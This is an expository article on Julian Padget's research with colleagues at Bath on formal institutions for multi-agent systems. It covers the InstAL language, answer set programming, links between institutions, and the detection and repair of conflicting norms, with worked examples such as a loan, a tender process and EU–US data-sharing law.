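# Julian Padget's research on norm interplay, conflict and change in multi-agent systems

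## Institutions written as computable rules, 1997–2006

Julian Padget is a computer scientist at the University of Bath in England who works on multi-agent systems, which are collections of autonomous programs, called agents, that act and communicate in a shared environment. Much of this research concerns norms, which are rules about what agents may, must or must not do, and which agents can break. The study of systems whose agents are guided by norms is known as NorMAS, short for normative multi-agent systems. With Marina De Vos, also at Bath, and various doctoral students and outside coauthors, Padget has developed a way to write the norms of an artificial society as a formal institution, which is a set of norms and state-changing rules that a computer can run and check. The group has used it to study how institutions affect one another, how to find and repair contradictions between their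 norms, and how to revise norms while a system is running.

Padget's publications, listed on the page *Julian A. Padget* in the dblp computer science bibliography, begin in the 1980s with computer algebra and the programming language Lisp, and include a 1984 doctoral thesis from Bath. The first listed publication on agents dates from 1997. Padget's current University of Bath profile lists norm representation and reasoning alongside interests such as distributed ledgers, privacy and models of narrative.

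The case for explicit norms rests on the nature of open systems, which agents may join or leave at any time. In *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explained that different people build these agents, in different programming languages, to serve different parties with their own goals. No agent has access to another's internal state. A designer therefore cannot make the system orderly by programming the agents well, because other people wrote most of them. The designer can instead publish rules about observable conduct, as human societies do for their markets and universities.

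The infrastructure can enforce such rules either by making violations impossible or by allowing them and attaching consequences. Padget's work with De Vos and Owen Cliffe, then a doctoral student at Bath, takes the second approach. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget wrote in *Modelling normative frameworks using answer set programing* (2009) that people can break laws and contracts at their discretion and face the consequences. A computational account of norms has to allow for this.

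### From the fish market to organ allocation

The first institution in this line of work was a fish auction. *The Virtual FM*, a page from Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), describes the traditional market as several linked scenes. Fishermen deliver their boxes in one scene, buyers register in another, and in the main scene an auctioneer calls prices in descending order and buyers bid. Buyers then collect their fish and sellers their money, in separate scenes. Padget worked with Juan Rodríguez-Aguilar, Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra to turn this market into software, which they presented in *FM96.5 A Java-based electronic auction house* (1997).

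A running program shows that an auction can work, but it is hard to prove things about, so the next steps were towards mathematical description. At a 1998 workshop, Padget and a colleague presented a preliminary model of the market, published as *A π-calculus Model of a Spanish Fish Market* (Padget and Bradford, 1999). The π-calculus is a notation for processes that run side by side and exchange messages. Esteva, Padget and Sierra (2002) then described a language for institutions in general in *Formalizing a language for institutions and norms*, first presented in 2001. They argued that a physical trading house earns some trust just from its premises and assets, but an electronic one has no such baseline. They proposed that a published institution could supply that trust, with norms, scenes and roles that translate into process algebra or logic, so that people could state norms formally and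 prove things about them.

By 2003 the research had turned to medicine. dblp lists two journal articles from that year by Javier Vázquez-Salceda, Ulises Cortés, Padget, Antonio López-Navidad and Francisco Caballero. One formalizes an electronic institution for distributing human tissues, and the other treats organ allocation as an extension of an existing agent-mediated institution named Carrel. Errors in such rules are more serious than errors in fish trading. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, compared institutions with safety-critical systems and wrote that institutions will be really useful only when one can prove that a given property holds, or fails, in every possible encounter.

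### The parts of an institution

That demand shaped the model that Cliffe built with De Vos and Padget, who supervised the doctoral work. A designer of norms has two jobs at once, as Cliffe (2007), in *Specifying and Analysing Institutions in Multi-agent Systems Using Answer Set Programming*, observed: to describe what actions do over time, and to regulate them through permissions and obligations. With both in play it is hard to tell whether the finished rules express what the designer wanted. An early version, in Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2006), in *Specifying and analysing agent-based social institutions using answer set programming*, covered the institutions of property and exchange. The fuller model has five parts, which Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, in *Embedding Landmarks and Scenes in a Computational Model of Institutions*, write as

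I = ⟨E, F, C, G, Δ⟩.

E is the set of events. External events, also called observable or exogenous events, happen in the world regardless of the rules, such as sending a message or firing a gun. Institutional events exist only because the rules define them. They are either institutional actions, such as a murder or a marriage, or violations. Every institutional action *e* has a matching violation, viol(*e*), which occurs when *e* happens without permission.

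F is the set of fluents, facts that can become true or false as events occur. The state of the institution at any moment is simply the set of fluents then true. Some fluents belong to the domain, such as who owns what. The others are normative and come in the same forms everywhere:

- pow(*e*), institutional power: event *e* is able to take effect.
- perm(*e*), permission: event *e* may occur without violation.
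- obl(*e*, *d*, *v*), obligation: event *e* must occur before the deadline event *d*, or else the violation *v* occurs.

G contains the generation rules, which produce a further institutional event when a given event occurs and the current state meets a condition. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held that an act in one setting can count as a different act in another. The 2006 workshop paper *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, by Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, gives the example of a wedding ceremony, which counts as a civil marriage only if the couple have a licence. The two events happen at the same instant because they are the same occurrence described in two ways.

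C contains the consequence rules. These also take an event and a condition, but they produce changes of state, specifying which fluents to initiate and which to terminate. For instance, submitting a paper to a conference may give the organisers permission to redistribute it. Δ is the initial state, the set of fluents that are true when the institution is created.

The model depends on the distinction between power and permission. If the person conducting a wedding has no power to marry people, the ceremony has no institutional effect and nobody is married, but there is not necessarily a violation. If an event lacks permission, it still takes place with all its consequences, but a violation event also occurs. The language has no separate fluent for prohibition because an event without permission is prohibited.

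Cliffe and colleagues specify a Dutch auction in which the auctioneer can have the power to make a declaration without having permission to make it. When the time for bids runs out, the auctioneer gains the power to declare the item sold, unsold or in conflict between bidders, but gains permission only for the declaration that fits the bids received. If the auctioneer has one bid and announces "unsold", the announcement is valid and the bidder counts as notified, but the announcement is also a violation. If the designers had withheld the power as well, the false declaration would have had no effect on the auction.

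### From one event to the next state

Each step begins with a single external event. The first task is to find everything that the event amounts to. Starting from a set that contains only the external event, the procedure of Cliffe and colleagues adds

1. any institutional action that a generation rule yields, provided its condition holds and the action has power;
2. any violation that a generation rule yields, for which no power is necessary;
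3. viol(*e*) for each event *e* in the set that lacks permission;
4. the violation *v* of any current obligation whose deadline is in the set.

Adding events to the set may trigger further additions, so the procedure goes through the list again until nothing new appears. It must stop because it never removes an event and there are finitely many events.

Only then does the state change. Every event in the finished set, external or institutional, may trigger consequence rules. Let INIT be all the fluents that these rules initiate, and TERM all those they terminate, together with any obligation whose required event or deadline has just occurred. If S is the old state, the new one is

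S′ = (S − TERM) ∪ INIT.

A fluent that no rule initiates or terminates keeps its value, a property called inertia. Every condition refers to the old state S, so a power that one event confers cannot be used until the next event. If the rules both initiate and terminate the same fluent, it is true in the next state. In C+, a comparable language for describing actions, the corresponding rules would make the action impossible. Cliffe and colleagues chose differently because an institution has to handle events that have already happened in the world and should always reach a next state.

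Much of this resembles the event calculus, an older logic for tracking how events change facts. The consequence rules have equivalents there, but according to Cliffe and colleagues the generation rules do not.

### Bob's loan

The worked example in the same paper is an institution for lending money, and its one norm is that whoever borrows must repay before leaving. The designers wrote it in InstAL, the Bath group's language for specifying institutions. InstAL rules are close to English. The line `msg_borrow(A) generates borrow(A);` makes a message asking for money count as borrowing, and `borrow(A) terminates pow(borrow(A));` prevents a second loan on top of the first. The variable A stands for any agent, and the software expands each rule into one copy per agent. This example has only one agent, Bob.

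Bob can send three messages, to borrow, pay back or leave, and each has a corresponding institutional action. All six events are always permitted, so Bob can break the rules only by failing to meet the obligation. At the start, the only power is the power to borrow.

| What Bob does | Institutional events | State afterwards, leaving out the six permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | Power to borrow |
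| Borrows | borrow | Loan; obligation to repay before leaving; powers to repay and to leave |
| Borrows, then repays | payback | No loan, obligation or power |
| Borrows, then leaves | leave, nonpay | Loan |

Suppose first that Bob sends the leaving message before borrowing anything. The generation rule would turn the message into the action of leaving, but that action has no power yet, so the set of events contains only the message and the state doesn't change. The designers intended this, since there is no point in leaving an agreement one has not entered.

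If Bob borrows, the message generates the action borrow. The consequence rules then create the loan, the obligation obl(payback, leave, nonpay) and the powers to repay and leave, and they remove the power to borrow. Repayment ends the loan and discharges the obligation. No rule restores the power to borrow, so each borrower can take only one loan.

Leaving first goes differently. The message generates leave, which now has power. But leave is also the deadline of the outstanding obligation, and so on the next pass through the list the violation nonpay joins the set. In the new state the obligation has gone, since its deadline has passed, and so have the powers to repay and leave. The loan remains. (The published diagram of states still shows the power to leave at this point, although the printed rules remove it. Bob cannot repay in either version.)

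Nonpay triggers no consequence rule, so the violation brings no fine or loss of standing, and if Bob later sends the money, the message no longer counts as repayment. The model allows sanctions as consequences of a violation, but here the designers left them out and used a separate enforcement institution to deal with the debt. Even with a complete set of sanctions, the institution would only record them. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, an overview of the language, stress that the framework only observes events and keeps the social state up to date, and that handling violations is up to the participants.

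### Searching every trace

Bob's case is small enough to work by hand. For larger cases, the Bath group uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a program states the conditions on a solution and a solver looks for every set of facts, called an answer set, that meets them. Rules may contain "not p", which holds when there is no way to derive p from the program. This suits inertia well, because a fluent carries over to the next instant if it holds now and nothing terminates it.

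The translator turns an InstAL specification into a logic program. Cliffe and colleagues describe three other programs that go to the solver with it. A base program, the same for every institution, contains the general rules for inertia, obligations and the occurrence of events. A trace program sets how many events to consider, and a query program states the property of interest. A trace is a sequence of external events, and each answer set contains one trace with all the institutional events and states that follow from it. The translation is proven sound and complete, meaning that every trace that fits the query appears as an answer set and every answer set is a genuine trace. The proof shows that the program matches the formal model, but designers still need the queries to check whether the rules express what they meant.

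For the loan, Cliffe and colleagues asked for traces in which Bob takes a loan and never settles it. They report a single trace of two messages, in which Bob borrows and then leaves. The printed query is looser than their description because, read literally, it excludes only one of the nine possible two-message sequences, borrowing followed by repayment. It would therefore also return sequences in which Bob never borrows. Their single result is right if one counts only sequences in which every message has an effect.

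The designer has to choose the length of the traces beforehand, because the software replaces every variable in the program with concrete values before solving, and this requires a known, finite number of instants of time. With a length of one, the solver finds no trace in which Bob defaults, because defaulting takes two messages, and a designer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the institution is safe. A length of two is enough for Bob, since the institution has only four reachable states and all of them can be reached within two messages. In a larger institution the sufficient length is harder to see, and the search grows quickly as traces get longer. Even Bob's three messages allow 59,049 sequences of length ten. A search that finds nothing wrong therefore shows only that nothing goes wrong in encounters up to the chosen length. Unless someone also shows that longer traces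 reach no new states, this falls short of the proof about all possible encounters that Cliffe and colleagues set as their goal.

The limit matters less once a system is running. Padget and colleagues describe using the same specification as a monitor that computes one new state as each event arrives.

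## Connecting one institution to another, 2006–2016

The loan institution had no remedy once Bob left without paying. Real lenders rarely depend on the contract alone, because a breach of contract is also a breach of civil law and a court can deal with it. Cliffe and colleagues' 2006 workshop paper on multiple institutions starts from this example. They argue that a contract and the civil law are separate, and that a contract could exist with no law behind it. But the law gives the contract more force, because the injured party can reasonably expect someone elsewhere to punish the offender.

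Cliffe and colleagues called a set of institutions with such connections a multi-institution, and believed they were the first to examine how the connections work. They thought the connections could let one institution delegate a job such as enforcement to another, or let a designer describe a society at several levels, with more specific rules at the lower ones.

### Power over another institution

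Cliffe and colleagues extended institutional power across the boundary between institutions. Agents are free to join an institution or stay out, and in the same way, they argued, it should be up to each institution whether others can change its state. The state of an institution can therefore contain three kinds of power for an outside institution *j*:

- pow(*j*, *e*): *j* can bring about the event *e* here.
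- inipow(*j*, *f*): *j* can make the fluent *f* true here.
- termpow(*j*, *f*): *j* can make the fluent *f* false here.

The definition of the power over events changed only slightly, to name the institution that holds the power. The powers over fluents were new and were defined only for domain fluents, such as the existence of a loan, so an outside institution cannot directly grant permissions or impose obligations. It has to generate an event, and the receiving institution's consequence rules then determine how the norms change.

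The procedure that determines which events an external event generates now applies generation rules from one institution to another, provided the receiving institution's state contains the necessary power. When no new events are generated, all the institutions change state together.

### An enforcer for Bob's loan

Cliffe and colleagues then connected the loan to an enforcement institution, which they wrote in general terms so that it could serve other contracts. When Bob borrows, the loan institution also submits the loan as a contract. Acceptance makes the contract valid and gives the loan institution the power to generate a contract violation and the dissolution of the contract in the enforcement institution. The enforcement institution gains the power to generate a repayment in the loan institution.

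| External event | Loan institution | Enforcement institution |
|---|---|---|
| Bob borrows | borrow; the loan begins | submitContract, acceptContract; the contract becomes valid |
| Bob repays | payback; the loan ends | dissolveContract; the contract ends |
| Bob leaves without repaying | leave, nonpay; the loan remains | contractViolation; an obligation to apply a sanction begins |
| Someone then fines Bob | payback; the loan ends | applySanction, dissolveContract, badGov; the contract ends |

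The earlier query for unpaid loans had returned one trace for the loan institution alone, but it returned none for the combined model. Cliffe and colleagues conclude that no trace, up to the length searched, leaves a loan unpaid.

The query checks only whether the loan fluent is still true, and one of the connecting rules treats a fine as repayment, which ends the loan. The rules don't specify the size of the fine or whether any of it reaches the lender, and they don't require Bob to have done anything wrong. In the published state diagram, someone who fines Bob straight after the loan commits a violation, but the fine still settles the debt.

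The search also had to be long enough to include a fine. Bob can borrow and leave in two events with the loan still open, so a search of length two would have found the old trace again. In longer traces, the loan closes only if somebody imposes the fine, which is the only event the diagram shows after Bob leaves unpaid. No rule can force a fine, because it is an external event. If one also counts sequences in which Bob keeps sending messages that have no effect, the debt can stay open for as long as the search lasts. The safer conclusion is that the combined model always contains a way to close the loan, which the loan institution alone did not.

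The model includes an obligation to apply the sanction before the contract dissolves, and the violation for missing that deadline is badGov. Under the printed rules, however, once Bob has gone, only a fine can dissolve the contract. If nobody fines Bob, the deadline never arrives and no violation occurs. If somebody does, the sanction and its deadline fall in the same step, and the procedure generates badGov even though the sanction was applied, because it checks only that the deadline has occurred. The diagram shows badGov at that point. A timeout would have been a better deadline.

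There are no consequences for badGov either. To punish a negligent enforcer, the designer would have to add another institution above the enforcement institution. Cliffe and colleagues note a parallel with work by Davide Grossi, Huib Aldewereld and Frank Dignum on layered norms, in which enforcement is essentially delegated to the next level.

### Composite, multi- and merged institutions

Institutions can govern the same agents without such powers over one another. Li's *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (2013), a summary of doctoral work under Padget and De Vos, compares the multi-institution with two alternatives. The three differ in how much autonomy each institution keeps.

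Each member of a composite institution has its own rules and its own state, which no other member can affect. The members share the agents they govern, as when one company must obey the laws of several countries. The agents can treat the whole set as one institution, without knowing which member deals with which event.

In a multi-institution, each member institution keeps its own rules and state, but other members can generate events in it or change its facts. Li's summary describes a hierarchy in which superior institutions act on inferior ones, but the original model does not require a hierarchy. In the loan example, each institution has some power over the other.

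A merged institution replaces its members with a single new institution that contains all their norms, much as two companies might combine their procedures after a merger. The combined norms must not contradict each other. The finished thesis of the same title, by Li (2014), renames composite institutions "coordinated" and multi-institutions "interacting", but keeps "merged".

Autonomous institutions are designed separately, so they can place incompatible demands on the same agent. Li mainly studied how to find and repair these conflicts, which for multi-institutions required a fuller account of how the institutions are connected.

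### Bridge institutions

In the 2006 example, Cliffe and colleagues made loans enforceable by adding six connecting rules to the loan institution. All six mention events in the enforcement institution, so the extended loan institution could no longer be used without it. This dependence is inconvenient when one team writes every institution, but it is a bigger problem for legal systems, because the people who write laws are unlikely to change them to fit a model.

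Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems*, modelled companies and individuals who act under several jurisdictions at once. Li credits that paper with the first discussion of bridge institutions. A bridge institution is a separate specification that contains only the connections between other institutions, so those institutions can stay unchanged.

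The 2016 overview of InstAL by Padget and colleagues illustrates a bridge with a tendering process, in which an organisation asks for bids on a building contract. The process has four institutions, one each for publication, review, decision and notification. In the publication institution, publishing a request for tenders counts only if the agent has the role of requester. Publication then gives every bidder the power and permission to register a bid. A bidder who registers must submit the bid before the closing date, or a violation called lateSubmission occurs.

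The bridge joins the four institutions with two kinds of rule. A cross-generation rule turns an institutional event in one institution into an external event in another. For example,

`intSubmissionDue(RFT) xgenerates reviewStarts(RFT);`

means that when submissions close for a request for tenders (RFT), the review institution receives the event reviewStarts. Since this arrives as an external event, the review institution's own generation rules determine what it counts as. Similar rules connect review to decision and decision to notification. Some have conditions: when the decision is due, the bridge generates an acceptance for a successful bid and a rejection for an unsuccessful one.

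A cross-consequence rule lets an event in one institution make a fact true or false in another. Whenever someone submits a bid, the bridge copies its details into the review institution. When the review begins, another rule passes them on to the decision institution. This gives the reviewers and decision-makers the facts they need, although neither of their institutions has rules for collecting bids.

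Padget and colleagues follow one tender from start to finish. An agent named Ting publishes a request, and Alice and Bob submit bids for the same building. Bob's bid, the second, makes the fact readyForReview true in the review institution. The external event reviewDue later counts, in a single step, as the end of the review in one institution and, through the bridge, as the start of the decision phase in another. Obligations to decide on both bids begin in the decision institution. The decision-makers accept Alice's bid and reject Bob's. When the decision falls due, one event produces both notices in the notification institution, and the process ends with a contract for Alice.

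The powers from the 2006 model are still necessary, but the designer now declares them in the bridge. For each event or fact that crosses a boundary, the designer declares a power and specifies which institution holds it over which other, a task that Padget and colleagues call housekeeping. Cliffe and colleagues had wanted each institution to control who could affect it, but in the tendering example whoever writes the bridge makes that choice for all four institutions. This overrides nobody's wishes, because one designer or team wrote the whole process. If the institutions had different owners, someone would have to decide who may write the bridge.

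The main benefit is modularity. A designer can focus on the events of one activity at a time, test each institution separately, and then connect them and test again. Padget and colleagues compare this with unit testing in programming and recommend it over modelling everything first. It probably simplifies the designer's work more than the solver's computation, because testing the whole process still has to include the events of all four institutions.

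Padget and colleagues acknowledge "a degree of artificiality" in the tendering example, because they work only on the design and supply the events themselves. In a deployed system, the events would come from people or agents. They show parts of a single trace, which follows a correct order and reaches the desired outcome. They do not report an exhaustive search over other orders, though one is possible, so the example illustrates how bridges work but does not test whether its rules are sound. The overview also lists projects that used InstAL with simulated agents, including avatars in the virtual world Second Life and vehicles in a traffic simulation.

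The language imposes other limits. InstAL has no clock, so a designer cannot specify that bidding lasts a week and must instead name an event, such as the closing of submissions, that comes from outside the model. Padget and colleagues think this frustrates newcomers at first but leads to cleaner models. They are less positive about the expertise required. Designers need substantial knowledge of logic and logic programming, and even then they struggle to foresee everything a set of rules implies, because people are poor at reasoning about many possible orders of events. Designers also have to write each connection by hand, and if they forgot one, an event in one institution would have no effect in the next.

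### COIN and the wider research community

The multi-institution paper appeared at COIN, a series of workshops on coordination, organizations, institutions and norms in agent systems. Padget co-edited at least four of the series' volumes. Cliffe and colleagues cite the volume from the 2005 workshops, which Padget edited with seven others. dblp lists the other three, from the workshops in 2007 (Honolulu and Durham), 2009 (Budapest, Pasadena and Turin) and 2016 (Singapore and The Hague).

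Researchers on norms also meet at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, which began a series on normative multi-agent systems in 2007. Three of Schloss Dagstuhl's seminar reports, each titled *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, list the participants. Padget is listed in the 2015 report, on a seminar that planned a handbook of the field, and in the 2018 report, on the responsibility of autonomous systems. The 2012 report lists De Vos but not Padget. De Vos also coauthored the chapter on computational models in the book that grew out of the 2012 seminar, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, to which Padget did not contribute.

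Padget's view of where the research was heading is clearest in *Situating COIN in the cloud* (Padget 2013), an invited paper for the June 2012 COIN workshop. Padget described the field's central question as whether, and how, social structures that people have developed over time can work in societies of programs, or of people and programs together. Everyday social applications were moving to cloud computing, so Padget expected new developments to come from there too. Padget reviewed some technologies that institutions might use, including complex event processing, which looks for significant patterns in a flow of events, and stream reasoning, which draws conclusions from data as they arrive. Both would suit a model in which every change of state begins with an event.

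Padget wrote in the same paper that how a system should acquire and represent its social rules was still an open problem, and that recent experience in information retrieval and language processing suggested that "the statistical may yet oust the logical".

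## Finding and repairing conflicts between institutions, 2010–2014

Padget and De Vos had already tried one way for a system to acquire its rules, using logic-based machine learning. They developed the method with Domenico Corapi and Alessandra Russo of Imperial College London and Ken Satoh of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. People find it hard to spot errors in a formal set of norms or to work out the right correction, and the method addressed this problem.

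### Learning rules from use cases

Designers who cannot tell which rule is at fault may still know what should happen in a particular situation. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) presents a method in which the designer records this as a use case, a sequence of events with a list of results that should or should not follow. A solver runs the institution on those events. If the results differ from the list, a learning program searches for rule changes that would make them match.

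The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and background knowledge. From two birds that fly, it can learn the rule that birds fly. Given a penguin that does not fly, it can then add one condition to the rule, so that birds fly unless they are penguins. Corapi and colleagues measure the size of a revision by counting its steps, each of which adds or deletes a condition, adds a fact or deletes a rule. The program selects the revision with the fewest steps. The designer decides beforehand which events and facts the program may use in new rules.

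Their example is an institution for agents who each hold some blocks of a file. After downloading a block, an agent must share one before downloading another, but VIP agents can download freely. The first draft had six rules, and one of them ended an agent's permission after every download:

```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).
```

This means that if agent X downloads a block B at instant I, X loses permission to download any block B2. The designer had forgotten the VIPs. The use case contained six downloads, including two by a VIP named Charlie, who shared nothing in between and should not have committed a violation. Only the last download, by Alice, should have been one. The learning program added the missing exception:

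```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).
```

Another rule contained a typing error. It should have recognised a download by agent X from agent Y, but the designer had typed Y twice. In its first revision, the program deleted the whole condition, so the institution recorded downloads at every instant, whether or not anyone had downloaded anything. This produced unwanted violations throughout, but it fitted the use case, which had ruled out only a few particular violations. The designer then specified that Alice's last download should be the only violation and the only misuse. With this change, the program corrected the variable and added a missing rule defining misuse. The run took 23 seconds on a desktop computer.

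The program had found the smallest change that fitted the examples, but the examples were too weak. Corapi and colleagues therefore show the designer the proposed revisions and their consequences, and let the designer choose. They also show that the method would arrive at the intended rules if it had a complete set of use cases, which they call an ideal case. Computation time grows with the number of rules, time steps and errors, and especially with the range of new rules the designer allows. They leave for later work how to choose between several acceptable revisions and how to revise institutions that interact.

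### Comparing institutions event by event

Li's thesis took up the second problem. When several institutions govern the same agents, disagreements between the institutions can replace the examples a designer would otherwise write by hand, but those disagreements must first be found.

Li runs the same trace through every institution. Each institution responds to the events it recognises and ignores the rest, and after each event the software compares the institutions' states in pairs. There are two kinds of conflict:

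- In a weak conflict, a fluent that both institutions use is true in one and false in the other. Typically, one institution permits an event that the other prohibits. An agent can avoid a violation by not performing the action.
- In a strong conflict, one institution obliges an agent to do something that the other prohibits. The agent has to violate one of the two norms.

Li's main example has three institutions with overlapping territory: Castle, Lord and Realm. All three oblige men over 16 to serve in the army once they register. Lord and Realm later announce an exemption for only sons, but Castle does not recognise the announcement. After the announcement, Castle still obliges Tom, an only son, to serve, while Lord and Realm prohibit it, so Castle has a strong conflict with each of them and a weak conflict over the permission. In a second trace, the king demands that two castles go to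 war. Realm permits both to fight, but Lord permits only the one under attack, which produces another weak conflict. The program reports five conflicts in all.

An agent can use the program to check one planned course of action, and a designer can use it to check every trace up to a chosen length. The designer's check has the same limit as the searches for a single institution.

### A penalty under two laws

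The definition of a weak conflict covers any shared fluent, including facts that are not norms. This matters in the case that *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) takes from private international law. A British company is selling software to an Italian one, and they want their contract to fix in advance the compensation for poor performance. Article 1384 of the Italian Civil Code lets a judge reduce such a penalty if the debtor has partly performed the obligation or the penalty seems excessive. Li and colleagues write that British law has no counterpart.

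They modelled the two laws as separate institutions and gave both the same trace:

1. The companies agree on a payment of 1,000 euros and a penalty of 10,000.
2. The Italian company pays only 500 euros.
3. The British company demands the penalty.
4. The actual damage is set at 5,000 euros.
5. A judge reduces the compensation to 5,000.

The British model has no events for the last two steps. The software inserts empty events in their place so that the two sequences have the same length and the program compares states from the same moments. After the last step, the program reports two conflicts. Compensation of 10,000 euros is a fact only in the British model, and compensation of 5,000 euros is a fact only in the Italian one.

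Both reports concern a single disagreement. The two laws answer the same question differently, and the amount due depends on which one applies. Their norms do not contradict each other, because neither law requires something that the other forbids. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use "conflict" informally for any difference in legal interpretation. They argue that the companies need to know about such differences so that they can name a jurisdiction in the contract.

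The program could find the difference only because the modellers had encoded it, by giving the Italian model a rule for reductions and the British model none. The case shows that the mechanism works, but not that it can discover a difference that lawyers have missed. The result also depends on how complete the models are. The British model leaves out English law's rule against penalties, under which a court can refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion.

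The comparison also requires both models to use the same name for the same concept. Li and colleagues assume that they do, and leave matching legal terms to future work. The program would miss the conflict if the models used different names for compensation, and it could report a false conflict if they used one name for two different legal concepts.

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman had published a method in 2009 that needs no trace. As Li describes it, it compares norms directly by unification, which looks for values of the variables that make two logical expressions identical. A prohibition conflicts with a permission or obligation if some values make both apply to the same agent, role and action at the same time. The repair excludes those values from one of the norms. For example, if one norm forbids everyone to enter a building and another permits Alice to enter, the repair can exclude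 Alice from the prohibition.

Li objects that comparing norms in isolation misses many conflicts, because they appear only after a particular sequence of events. For example, the three institutions agree about Tom until the announcement. Li also knew of no published implementation of the earlier method. Direct comparison, however, does not depend on choosing the right trace, or a long enough one.

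### Facebook between two laws

When institutions can change one another's states, conflicts can also arise inside a single institution. Li studies this using a 2013 dispute over data that Facebook's Irish subsidiary shared with the US National Security Agency. The model has an institution each for Facebook, EU privacy law and US surveillance law, and a bridge institution that connects them. A request to Facebook for data counts as a request to export data under the EU law and as a request to collect data under the US law.

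| Institution | Condition | Effect of a request if the condition holds | Does it hold for the NSA and the user Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Facebook trusts the party asking | Permission to share | Yes |
| EU privacy law | The party can protect the data | Permission to share | No |
| US surveillance law | The data are of interest and the party is a security department | Permission and obligation to share | Yes |

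The bridge also lets the two laws change Facebook's norms. The EU law ends Facebook's permission to share if the data lack protection, and the US law gives Facebook both a permission and an obligation. This goes further than the 2006 model of Cliffe and colleagues, in which an outside institution could directly change only domain facts.

Because Facebook has only one state and each fluent in it has only one value, comparing states is no longer enough to find conflicts. Li therefore looks at how events change the state. A derived weak conflict occurs when one event both initiates and terminates the same fluent, whichever institutions are responsible. A derived strong conflict occurs when an event initiates an obligation and terminates the permission for the same action.

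Under these definitions, the printed rules produce both kinds of conflict as soon as the NSA asks for Bob's data. Facebook's rule and the US law initiate the permission to share while the EU law terminates it, which is a derived weak conflict. The US law also initiates an obligation to share, which creates a derived strong conflict. The two laws also conflict directly, because the US law obliges sharing and the EU law does not permit it.

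Li writes that the fluent is always terminated in such cases. The printed formula for the next state gives the opposite result, because initiation overrides termination, as in the original model. Under the formula, Facebook would keep its permission despite the EU law's intervention. Either way, the disagreement is not visible in the next state, so the detection program has to check for it one step earlier.

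The conflict arises because the initial state does not include the condition that the NSA can protect the data. If the designer added it, the EU model would permit the sharing and the conflict would disappear. The Irish data protection authority had ruled that Facebook's subsidiary was not breaking EU law. Li does not assess the merits of that ruling, but much of the real dispute was about whether the law's conditions were met, which the model takes as an input.

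### Repairing the lower institution

Li's repair procedure, CI-RES, treats the conflicts the program has found as negative examples, which are results that must not occur when the same traces run again. Someone first has to rank the institutions. In each conflict, the procedure revises the lower-ranked institution and leaves the higher one unchanged.

The software generates possible changes to the lower institution's rules, mainly by adding or deleting conditions. For one Castle rule with four conditions, it lists four possible deletions and six possible additions. The solver counts all changes equally and looks first for a repair that needs one change, then for one that needs two, and so on until it finds one.

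An institution cannot be revised in the same round in which it is the fixed standard for revising another. In the example, Realm ranks above Lord, and Lord ranks above Castle. Lord has to change to agree with Realm, but it has to stay fixed while Castle changes to agree with Lord. The five conflicts therefore take two rounds to resolve.

The smallest repair for the first trace measures two units. CI-RES adds the same condition to two of Castle's rules, one permitting army service and the other requiring it, so that neither applies to an only son. With this repair, the three institutions no longer conflict over Tom after the announcement.

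However, the institutions no longer agree about Tom before the exemption is announced. In the published state diagram, Lord and Realm oblige him to serve from when he registers until they announce the exemption. Under the revised rules, Castle never obliges or permits him to serve, which creates a new strong conflict in that interval. Li argues that revisions cannot introduce new conflicts because they give the disputed fluent a consistent value, but the learning task excludes only the conflicts already listed, each at its own instant. Castle could not have copied the timing of the exemption because it does not recognise the announcement. Running the detection program again should find the new conflict, but the thesis presents the repair as complete.

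The conflict over the war has a cheaper repair, which costs one unit. CI-RES deletes Lord's condition that a castle must be under attack before it may fight. Lord now permits any castle to fight on demand. Li describes Lord as a peace lover, and the deleted condition was the part of the rule that expressed this, so the smallest change removed the purpose of the rule. (The thesis prints the revised rule with the deleted condition still in it, but the text makes the intention clear.)

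Li gives two reasons for preferring small changes. They are easier for people to inspect, and they limit the computation. The search space grows quickly with the length of the rules. If an institution has E events and F fluents, the number of possible consequence rules with *d* conditions is at most

2F × E × (2F)^(*d*−1) × 2^(*mn*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of variables in the result and in the conditions. With 10 events, 20 fluents and one variable in each part, this allows about 1.3 million rules with three conditions and about 51 million with four. The bound counts candidate rules, and a complete repair may have to combine changes to several of them.

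Neither reason shows that the smallest change is a good one. In the 2013 summary of the project, Li acknowledged that not all the solutions are sensible and that the method needed a further way to refine them. The thesis adds that several repairs can have the same lowest cost and leaves additional criteria to future work. It also argues that a repair must always exist, because CI-RES could delete every rule and then no institution would initiate anything. That would work only if all the institutions lost their rules. If Castle alone lost its rules, it would permit nothing and still conflict with whatever Lord permits.

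### Who decides which institution ranks higher

The ranking determines which policy is kept. If Lord had ranked above Realm, CI-RES would have revised Realm's rules for war and left Lord's alone. The two sets of rules don't determine which is right, so the designer has to supply the ranking.

Li takes three traditional legal principles for resolving conflicts from the legal theorist Alf Ross: a later norm prevails over an earlier one, a norm from a higher authority over one from a lower authority, and a specific norm over a general one. These principles can disagree, for example when the later norm is also the more general. Li therefore lets the designer choose their order for each repair, and ranks whole institutions, which Li considers more realistic than ranking every norm. The higher institution therefore prevails on every point, even where the lower one has the more specific rule. In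 the 2013 summary, Li suggested that ranking individual norms might be worth exploring.

In some cases the order is fairly clear. Li's thesis describes a 2011 change to British visa rules that reduced the hours international students could work. The new limit could conflict with university studentships that require a minimum number of teaching hours. A university cannot override immigration law, so it would have to revise the studentship.

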